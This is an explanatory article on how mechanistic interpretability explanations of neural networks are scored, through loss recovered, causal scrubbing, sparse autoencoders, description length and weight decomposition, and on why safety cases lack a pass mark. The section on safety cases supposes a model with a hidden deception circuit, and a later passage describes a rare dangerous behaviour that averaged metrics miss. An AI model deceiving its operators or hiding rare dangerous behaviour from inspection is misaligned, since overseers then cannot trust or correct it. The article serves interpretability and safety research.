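# Explanation length, surprise accounting and proof size as measures of when a neural network has been explained well enough

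## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and why measure it in bits?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually grade an explanation by the share of the network's performance that survives when they keep only the explained parts, but they have no principled way to decide what share is enough. A few proposals add a second measure, the length of the explanation, given either as the length of a formal proof or in bits, the unit of information theory. The question of what is enough matters most to people who want to argue from a network's internals that an AI system is safe, because at some point they have to declare the explanation good enough.

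### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these numbers by parameters called weights, adds up the products in various combinations, and applies a simple operation such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results, called activations, become the input of the next layer, and the last layer's results are the output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI models have billions or trillions of parameters.

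A training program sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on average) and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model predicts the next word of a text, so its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of inputs on which the network's top answer is right. Two networks with 100% accuracy can still differ in loss, because one may give the right answers a higher probability than the other does.

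A developer who has trained a network can read every weight, run the network on any input, and still have no idea why it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as the remedy, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposals. One example is a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

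Labelling one part of a network falls well short of explaining the network. "This neuron responds to dogs" may be true, but nothing about the network's accuracy follows from it. To be measured numerically, an explanation has to be precise enough to predict the network's behaviour or put a bound on it, such as "at least 94% of answers will be correct".

### Ablation and faithfulness

The standard way to test an explanation is ablation. The researcher replaces part of the network's computation with a fixed value, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and checks how the output changes. If performance collapses, it depended on that part. The reverse experiment ablates everything except the parts that the explanation covers, to test whether those parts are sufficient. This experiment produces percentages such as "loss recovered", which measures how much of the gap in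 loss between a damaged baseline and the full model the explained parts close.

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour of a network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour and is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

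An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation the network performs. Even a perfect match between their outputs is only weak evidence of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

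A network that multiplies two-digit numbers might carry out something like long multiplication, or it might have stored all 8,100 products. Both accounts predict the same outputs for every pair of two-digit numbers, but their predictions differ once someone enters a three-digit number. Safety worries tend to concern inputs that nobody has tried yet, so it matters which account is right.

Ablation is better evidence than a comparison of outputs because it tests the network's internal parts, but careful work of this kind has still gone wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which specialists analyzed toy networks in detail. The networks were trained on group operations, such as composing two shuffles of a deck of cards. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

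### Why a safety case needs a stopping rule

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The practice began formally in the United Kingdom. Carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings now use it, and researchers increasingly argue that developers of the most capable AI models should too.

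Suppose someone making such a case wants to use interpretability to claim that nothing inside a model works to deceive its operators. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, analysts report that they found no deception circuit, but they examined only 30% of the model's computation, and the circuit may be in the other 70%. Examining 90% would shrink the gap without closing it, and a dangerous mechanism can be small. One that acts on a single input in a million hardly changes any average. At some point, the person making the case has to stop and claim that the model is explained well enough, and a reviewer can reasonably ask what rule they used to decide that.

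According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose many metrics for interpretability, but concede that the thresholds for success "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need to be calibrated by experience.

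Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider the problem from the position of someone who has to approve a deployment. They want the safety case to come with an explicit justification that the understanding behind it is sufficient, including a list of the simplifications in the argument and reasons for thinking each one is true enough for the decision. An auditor could then see the judgement and challenge it, but two people who disagree about whether a simplification is true enough would still have no calculation to settle the question.

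It is also unrealistic to wait for a complete explanation. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long worked towards fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Any interpretability evidence used in a safety case soon will be partial, and someone will have to specify how incomplete it is allowed to be.

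### Bits of surprise

The percentage of a network's performance that an explanation recovers is flawed as a stopping rule because it doesn't account for the explanation's length. A printout of every weight would score 100%. Ruling this out requires a unit that can measure both the length of an explanation and the size of its errors. Claude Shannon provided one, the bit, when he founded information theory in 1948.

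An event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. When a fair coin lands heads, p is 1/2 and the surprise is 1 bit. When a fair die shows a four, p is 1/6 and the surprise is log2(6), about 2.58 bits. An event that is certain to happen has zero surprise. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and we want their surprises to add. Heads and a four together have probability 1/12, and log2(12) is about 3.58, which is 1 plus 2.58. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) motivates the formula by requiring that surprise depend only on the probability of the event, be zero for a certain event, and add up over independent events.

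The same unit applies to networks. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To an observer who regards each answer as a coin toss, this is 1,000 bits of surprise. If an explanation of the network justifies a 99% probability of a right answer each time, independently of the others, each right answer carries only log2(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. The explanation therefore leaves about 14.5 bits unexplained across all 1,000 answers.

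### A rule and its exceptions

Bits also measure the length of texts. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code that sender and receiver have already agreed on. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. The simplest scheme that exploits this is the two-part code, in which the sender states a rule and then lists its exceptions.

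Here is a string of 32 bits, in groups of eight for legibility:

01010101 01010101 01000101 01010101

It alternates throughout, except that the 20th digit should be a 1 and is a 0. Let the agreed code work as follows. Five bits give the length of a repeating block, and the block itself comes next. Five more bits give the number of exceptions. Each exception then takes five bits for its position, since there are 32 positions and 2 to the power 5 is 32. Three possible rules compare like this:

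| Rule | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "0" | 6 | 15 | 80 | 86 |
| Repeat "01" | 7 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Use the whole string as one block | 37 | 0 | 5 | 42 |

Copying the string plainly takes 32 bits. The first rule is the shortest of the three but gives by far the longest message. The last rule has no exceptions but still takes more bits than plain copying. The second rule gives the shortest message because one extra bit in the rule removes fourteen exceptions.

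The five bits needed to specify a position are also its surprise, log2(32), when all 32 positions are equally likely. As Grünwald explains, once a rule assigns probabilities to the data, the natural code length for the data given the rule equals the surprise of the data under the rule. So the rule need not be a strict pattern. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s but otherwise no pattern. The rule "each digit is a 0 with probability 0.8" gives each 0 a code length of about 0.32 bits and each 1 about 2.32 bits, for a total of roughly 7,200 bits. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses would almost certainly not compress at all.

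The other half of the code, the length of the rule, depends on arbitrary choices. The example above used five bits for the block length, but a sender and receiver who had agreed in advance on a one-bit name for that exact string could transmit it in one bit. Grünwald treats this as a real problem for the simple version of the method, because the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, so the verdict may be arbitrary.

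The idealised measure of a string's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for long strings, although the constant can outweigh everything else for short ones. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so practical measures have to use narrower codes, which will always miss some regularities.

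### Length against error

When a network takes the place of the string, the explanation is the rule, and the exceptions are whatever the network does that the explanation fails to predict. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines the description length of a network's behaviour as the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to make it match the behaviour. This total is large for the printout of all the weights, which needs no correction but is enormously long. It is also large for a one-line slogan about the network, because almost everything is left to the corrections.

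A short description can still be useless to a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file compresses the original data, but that it is far from obvious that having the file helps anyone understand the data better. A low total in bits is evidence that somebody has found structure in the network, but it doesn't show whether a person can follow the resulting account.

A good explanation is short and leaves little unexplained. Shorter explanations tend to leave more unexplained, so a measure that uses both has to set how much extra length is justified by a given reduction in what is left unexplained. Gauderis and colleagues avoid setting this. They let the user choose how much error is tolerable and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit, which ranks the explanations that pass but doesn't help someone writing a safety case decide what the limit should be. Formal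 proofs about a network have a length and a tightness, meaning how close the proved figure comes to the true one, but no common unit for the two. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses bits for both. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds the surprise of the explanation to the surprise that remains given the explanation, so an extra bit of explanation is worth including only if it removes more than one bit of remaining surprise.

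## What do percentage-of-loss figures measure, and what do they miss?

The damaged baseline in loss recovered stands for having explained nothing. With all the losses measured on the same data, the formula is:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with only the explained parts) / (baseline loss − full model loss)

An explanation scores 0% if the stripped-down network built from it predicts only as well as the baseline, and 100% if it predicts as well as the full model. The score is negative if the stripped-down network does worse than the baseline, and above 100% if it does better than the full model.

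The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, and the version with only the explained parts has a loss of 3.35. The baseline loss might be 10 if the researcher damages the model badly, or 7 or 3.5 if the damage is milder.

| Baseline loss | Score of the explanation | Highest loss that would still score 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.65 / 7 = 95% | 3.35 |
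| 7 | 3.65 / 4 = 91% | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% | 3.025 |

The explanation is the same in every row. A 95% pass mark would let the loss rise by 0.35 with the most damaged baseline but only by 0.025 with the least damaged one, so the pass mark means little without a specified baseline.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the score to test precisely stated explanations. The analyst draws a simple diagram of the supposed computation and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose the claim is that part A checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and the network answers yes if either check succeeds. If so, A's activation on a list that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on a list that starts with 8. If a part is unimportant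 under the explanation, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on a random input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, then measures the loss.

This kind of swap is called a resampling ablation. Redwood Research preferred it to setting activations to zero or to their average because people who say that a part doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would still work if the part were deleted. Deleting a part can push the network into states that it never enters in normal use.

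The team tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They set 0% at the loss the network would have if the correct answers were shuffled. Different combinations of their claims about the network scored 88% and 84%, and all the claims together scored 72%. They also tested an account of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text sees "A" again and predicts "B". A simple version scored 35%, and a version that allowed information to flow along several more pathways scored 86%.

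It is hard to say how good 72% is, because the explanation looks mostly right against one defensible baseline and worse than no explanation against another. About 26% of the parenthesis strings were balanced, so a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of balance has a loss of 0.573. The version of the network that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. With the constant guess as the baseline, its score would be about −113%. That doesn't make the explanation worthless, since the network is very confident and a few confident mistakes are enough to produce a high loss.

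Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, came to a similar view a few months later. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote in a comment on the Redwood Research post. He added, as an intuition with no derivation, that scores like 95% would have made him sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct. He still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but he proposed judging explanations by whether people could use them, for example to construct inputs that make the network fail.

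### Sparse autoencoders and the training curve

Many of the percentages in recent papers come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rebuilds the activations at one point in a large network as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes how to compute loss recovered by running the large network three times: normally, with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, and with the activations at that point set to zero as the baseline.

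A score of 98% means that the network still predicts well after passing its activations through the dictionary at one point. The layers before and after that point run as usual, and nobody has explained them, so the score doesn't mean that anyone understands 98% of the network.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 98.2% on this measure for an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries trained on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues put the figure in a footnote because they considered it misleading. The autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The baseline is the model's loss when the residual stream is set to zero, which leaves the later layers with almost nothing to work on. That loss is very high, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

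They instead converted the increase in loss into training compute. A language model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly towards the end, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. With the autoencoder that scored 98.2% in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conversion for a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 have any noticeable effect. It then estimates which pieces matter at each position in a text, and on average 205 do. The losses and compute figures below come from the paper. The loss-recovered column applies the formula to those losses, with a baseline that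 gives each of the model's 50,277 tokens (words or parts of words) the same probability and so has a loss of ln(50,277), or about 10.83.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Every piece with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
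| Pieces with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

Keeping all the pieces and keeping only the most important ones differ by less than 4 points on loss recovered, but by 74 points on compute. The compute figure separates explanations much better when they are all fairly close to the full model.

This figure also depends on a reference point, the length of training. If the developers had trained the model for twice as long and gained almost nothing, the same loss would correspond to about half the percentage. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that comparing the figure across models assumes that the developers used compute about equally well in each. They know of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 autoencoder.

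### No natural zero

No single way of damaging a network is clearly the right one, and even which method does the most harm varies between networks. In language models, setting the residual stream to zero severely damages performance. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in networks that classify small photographs, zeroing activations did significantly less harm than replacing them with their mean. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that some researchers compute loss recovered against zero ablation and others against mean ablation, so their scores are not comparable.

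A researcher can avoid the arbitrary choice of denominator by measuring the change in loss directly, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does in studying autoencoders for the Qwen3 language models. This does not settle how large a change is acceptable, because an increase of 0.35 can't be judged large or small on its own.

### A perfect score for no explanation

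Using the whole network as its own explanation scores 100% whatever the baseline, as does the printout of every weight. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this when explaining why they prefer simple pieces. They say that without this preference, they could call the model "one big parameter component" and declare the job finished. Their training procedure penalises complicated pieces, but the percentages in the table above don't include that penalty.

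Counting how many dictionary entries are active at once doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary that uses one entry at a time. It can reproduce every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry. By the usual count it is as sparse as an autoencoder can be, but it is only an enormous lookup table. A measure of explanation length therefore has to include the dictionary as well as the active entries, and some researchers have tried to do this with description length.

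An analyst can also raise the score by claiming less, so the percentage alone favors vaguer explanations. In the parenthesis experiment, the score fell from 88% to 72% as Redwood Research added detail about how the network computes each quantity. They expected this, because each added claim permits more swaps, which give the explanation more chances to fail.

A wrong explanation can also score 100%. Suppose a network receives two random bits and should report whether they differ, but always repeats the first bit, so it is right half the time. The claim that it repeats the second bit is wrong, but swapping activations as that claim permits corrects as many answers as it spoils on average. The network is still right half the time, and its average loss stays the same.

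For autoencoders, the nearest equivalent is a good reconstruction built from the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 entries to recover them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the entries. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the failure is avoidable. Outside artificial tests, however, researchers don't know the true directions, so they can't check for this failure in the same way.

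### Once in a million tokens

Suppose that the language model in the invented example does something dangerous on one token in a million, and that the explanation omits this behaviour. On that token, the full model predicts its own dangerous output with near certainty, so its loss is close to 0. The explained version gives the same output a probability of about two in a billion, which is a loss of 20. Averaged over a million tokens, this error adds only 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 to the loss.

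With a baseline loss of 10, the score falls by 0.00002 / 7, or about 0.0003 percentage points. With a baseline of 3.5, it falls by 0.004 percentage points. For the score to fall by one full percentage point with the baseline of 10, the loss on that single token would have to be about 70,000. A test on a million randomly chosen tokens also has about a 37% chance of not including the behaviour.

More data would not help much. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* sets aside a billion tokens for evaluation. A one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about a thousand times in those tokens, but the average would still move by only 0.00002.

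Autoencoders also seem to be worse at learning rare features. When some directions in the artificial test were much more frequent than others, explained variance rose to 71%, and the autoencoders recovered 7 to 9% of the directions. According to Shi and colleagues, almost all of these were among the most frequent.

An analyst can address this by measuring the loss only on inputs where the behaviour occurs. Redwood Research did something like this for induction, selecting text in which induction was likely to help. An explanation that left out dangerous cases would do very badly on a dataset containing only those cases. But the dataset can include only the dangerous cases that somebody has already found. Searching for the worst case, over inputs or ablations, is a different kind of test from averaging and is closer to what a formal proof provides.

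### Recent papers and the missing pass mark

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report these percentages, generally without arguing for a score at which an explanation becomes good enough. On some tests, the scores are no longer informative. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to autoencoder training, reports that all but one of the designs it tested scored 1 or more on loss recovered, meaning that the language model did at least as well with rebuilt activations as with its own. A 95% pass mark would accept all of those designs, including ones that differ on other measures.

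Shi and colleagues list several recent estimates of how much existing decompositions capture, expressed as percentages of quantities other than loss. An autoencoder on one of Anthropic's Claude models explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. A tool that traces influence through an 18-layer model could route 61% of that influence through named features. Researchers studying another Claude model judged that they had a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has a way to convert one of these figures into another, so a safety reviewer could not apply a single pass mark to all of them.

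He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, come closest to a formal test with a threshold, although their score is a success rate rather than a loss. They replace the outputs of a set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, with those from a different prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the answer to the other prompt. Their statistical test can establish, with a stated chance of error, that swapping some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited.

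The test improves on the common practice of simply reading the success rate off a set of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, that practice led to accepting it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. But the test only checks whether an explanation clears a threshold. The analyst has to choose the threshold, and the choice affects the conclusion. He and colleagues compared five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting point. At a threshold of 90%, each needed two heads. At 95%, some needed two and others three.

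*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks what a finding about a network's internals entitles a researcher to conclude. It treats the choice of ablation and metric as part of the evidence, so researchers who followed it would at least have to report their baseline. The paper offers principles for reasoning but doesn't propose a number.

### What the percentages are good for

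Percentages remain popular partly because they are easy to compute. Loss recovered takes three runs of the network over the same text and no human judgement, and Gao and colleagues could compute it for GPT-4. Even *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark which includes loss recovered among its eight measures, takes under two hours per autoencoder on a single graphics card after a one-time setup, according to Shi and colleagues.

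The choice of baseline also does not matter when ranking explanations of the same part of the same network. For a fixed baseline and full model, the score falls linearly as the explained version's loss rises, so the explanation with the lower loss scores higher whichever baseline the researcher picked. In the invented example, a rival explanation with a loss of 3.2 would beat the one with 3.35 in every row of the table. This ordering is not guaranteed for explanations of different layers or different models, because each has its own baseline.

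Reconstruction metrics are also more reliable than most of the alternatives. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different versions of one autoencoder design, each from three random starting points, and checked whether SAEBench scores distinguished the versions. Only 7 of 34 metrics did so beyond what chance would explain, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

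*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared properly trained autoencoders with versions whose dictionary or encoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The trained ones did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons. But they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on a test of whether a single dictionary entry can identify a named concept, and in 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

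A ranking by loss recovered can be stable and still put the wrong explanation first. Shi and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on board-game records, where the researchers knew the position of every piece. One autoencoder design had the higher loss recovered, but another identified the state of the board as well or better. A fair ranking must also compare dictionaries of the same size because, as Gao and colleagues warn, a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily.

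## Can adding description length repair the percentages?

Loss recovered ignores length, so a printout of the whole network gets a perfect score. Two families of methods take length into account and already run on trained networks. The first measures how many bits it takes to transmit a network's activations using a sparse autoencoder. The second splits the network's weights into pieces and penalises explanations that use many pieces or complicated ones. Both help researchers choose between explanations, but the results depend on settings the researcher picks, and neither provides a threshold for when an explanation is good enough.

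### Inside a sparse autoencoder

In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, a layer's activations at each position in a text are a list of 768 numbers. The first half of a sparse autoencoder for that layer, the encoder, multiplies these numbers by learned weights to produce a much longer list, for example 25,000 numbers, one for each dictionary entry. It then sets nearly all of them to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few dozen. The remaining numbers are the strengths of the active entries.

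The decoder stores a direction for each entry, which is another list of 768 numbers. It multiplies each active entry's direction by the entry's strength and adds up the results to approximate the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between this sum and the original activations. During training, a penalty or a fixed limit keeps down the number of active entries, written L0.

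Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn the autoencoder into a two-part code. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who needs to rebuild them to within some tolerance. You send the decoder once. Then, for each token, you send a list of the active entries and their strengths. Naming one entry out of D takes log2(D) bits and its strength takes B bits, so the message for each token is at most

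L0 × (B + log2(D)) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of an existing autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, with 25,000 entries and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits for each active entry's strength and 14.6 for its index, a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A lookup table, at the other extreme, has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is ever active. They calculate that it takes 13,993 bits, but they multiply the 7 bits by the length of the index, whereas their own formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin.

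None of these figures includes the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that its size hardly matters for a large dataset, since you send it only once. That is true of the GPT-2 autoencoder, whose decoder holds 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The number of bits saved over direct transmission exceeds this after about 34,000 tokens. But the lookup table would have about 10^602 entries, and no dataset could offset that. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also leaves the dictionary out of the message length, treating it as something sender and receiver share. This is reasonable for comparing dictionaries of similar size, but it removes the term that was supposed to rule out lookup tables.

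### Choosing the size of the dictionary

With a fixed number of active entries, a larger dictionary can usually reconstruct the activations better, so reconstruction error alone favours the largest dictionary that the compute budget allows. Description length can favour a smaller one, because every extra entry makes the index longer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with many combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, then compared those with the same mean squared error on test images (0.0150). Choosing the sparsest of these would have meant choosing the one with the largest dictionary. But the description length, calculated with roughly 5 bits per strength, was lowest for a dictionary of intermediate size.

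The widest dictionaries had entries that looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, while the narrowest had entries that looked like small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had entries like pen strokes, which several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, whose images are much easier to judge by eye than a language model's activations.

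The same paper explains why sparsity is a poor substitute for length. Suppose features A and B are each present half the time, independently. A dictionary with one entry for each has an average of 1 active entry and needs 2 bits per token to record which are present. A dictionary with three entries, for "only A", "only B" and "both", has an average of 0.75 active entries but needs about 2.43 bits if each entry is encoded separately, so it is sparser but has a longer description. If A and B always occur together, using the entry for "both" reduces the message to 1 bit, so the description is shorter as well as sparser.

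Description length can also help choose the kind of dictionary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with small blocks of directions, so one entry could represent a range of related things, such as the different parts of a rabbit's face. Reconstruction error alone favours large blocks. On the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, three versions of the block design gave shorter descriptions than ordinary autoencoders, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. In a separate test on artificial data with known factors, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each factor's variance, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%.

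### Splitting the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the weights that compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which works on the weights directly. It treats all the weights as one long list and looks for components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. Each component should be simple, and a few should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.

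They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction, and a matrix of rank r combines r such operations. In the idealised version of the method, each component that the network uses on an input costs

log2(C) + α × rank bits.

C is the number of components, so log2(C) bits are enough to identify one, and α is the number of bits of precision for each unit of rank. The method is designed to minimise the total number of bits per input while keeping the sum of the components equal to the original weights.

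Training can't minimise this total directly because rank and the number of active components change in jumps. Braun and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of three smoother quantities: the squared difference between the summed components and the original weights, the change in output when only the k most influential components remain, and a penalty that tends to reduce rank.

They tested the method on toy networks simple enough to work out what the components should be. One network squeezes 40 features through 10 dimensions. The method found a component for each feature, and these components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. The method also found components that spanned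 two layers.

The method needed a lot of computation and worked only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with one that cuts each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Small helper networks estimate how important each piece is on each input. Training then weakens the less important pieces by random amounts and penalises both changes in the output and high importance estimates. On the 40-feature network, the new method recovered the right directions, with sizes correct to about 1%.

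The old and new methods gave different answers for the network with 100 functions. In the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output, attribution-based decomposition had found 100 components, roughly one per function, while stochastic decomposition found what looked like a single component of rank 50. The researchers now think the earlier answer was wrong because k was badly chosen, although they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect. The new method is also sensitive to its penalty on importance. When the penalty was too low, several pieces shared one function, and when it was too high, the output matrix split into too many pieces. Researchers can recognise a good setting on a toy network because they have some idea of the answer, which they lack for a language model.

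### From toy networks to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied stochastic decomposition to a two-layer model trained on induction, and then to GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 it used only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Most of GPT-2 isn't needed to complete two sentences, and training the decomposition can write new computation into the unused pieces. The resulting explanation can be shorter but describe a way of completing the sentences that GPT-2 doesn't use.

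The 2026 successor, which Bushnaq and colleagues used on their language model with 67 million parameters, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant components. They explain why the adversary is needed with a hypothetical decomposition that is really a lookup table, with a separate component built to give the right output on each training input. This decomposition fails once the other components have to be removable in any combination, because those components interfere with one another.

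The real decomposition resists the adversary only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when the output probabilities don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. They don't think complete resistance is desirable, since an adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they have no satisfying answer to how much is enough.

The pieces also don't give a shorter way to write down the whole network. Each takes either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the roughly 10,000 pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. The description is shorter for each individual input, because the 205 or so pieces that are important for it contain at most 0.8 million numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues say that even this count is a proxy, because a short list of weights doesn't guarantee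 that the computation they perform has a short description. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

Runs that differed only in their random starting point also found different pieces. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score about 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, we shouldn't expect runs to agree, but it is also harder to say what finding one of these decompositions shows.

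When Bushnaq and colleagues announced the method, they thought it was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on single matrices from larger models, with poor results. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For pieces from Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the language model chose correctly 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

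Cao and colleagues' method, which ties each piece to an entry in a sparse autoencoder, scored 62% on this test. They also applied it to a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. But they fixed the average number of active pieces at 32 for every method they compared, so description length did not determine how many pieces an explanation should use.

### How precision changes the winner

In the formula for autoencoders, description length can depend heavily on the precision of the numbers. The table gives the bits per token for the three ways of sending GPT-2's activations, again excluding the bits needed to send the dictionary.

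| Bits per number | Activations sent directly | Autoencoder | Lookup table | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,015 | 2,000 | Activations sent directly |
| 7 | 5,376 | 1,405 | 2,006 | Autoencoder |
| 32 | 24,576 | 3,030 | 2,031 | Lookup table |

The formula ranks the autoencoder first at every whole-number precision from 2 to 16 bits. At 32 bits, a common precision for storing numbers on computers, it ranks a useless lookup table first. Including the dictionary in the description length would rule out the lookup table, but sending the activations directly would still rank first at 1 bit.

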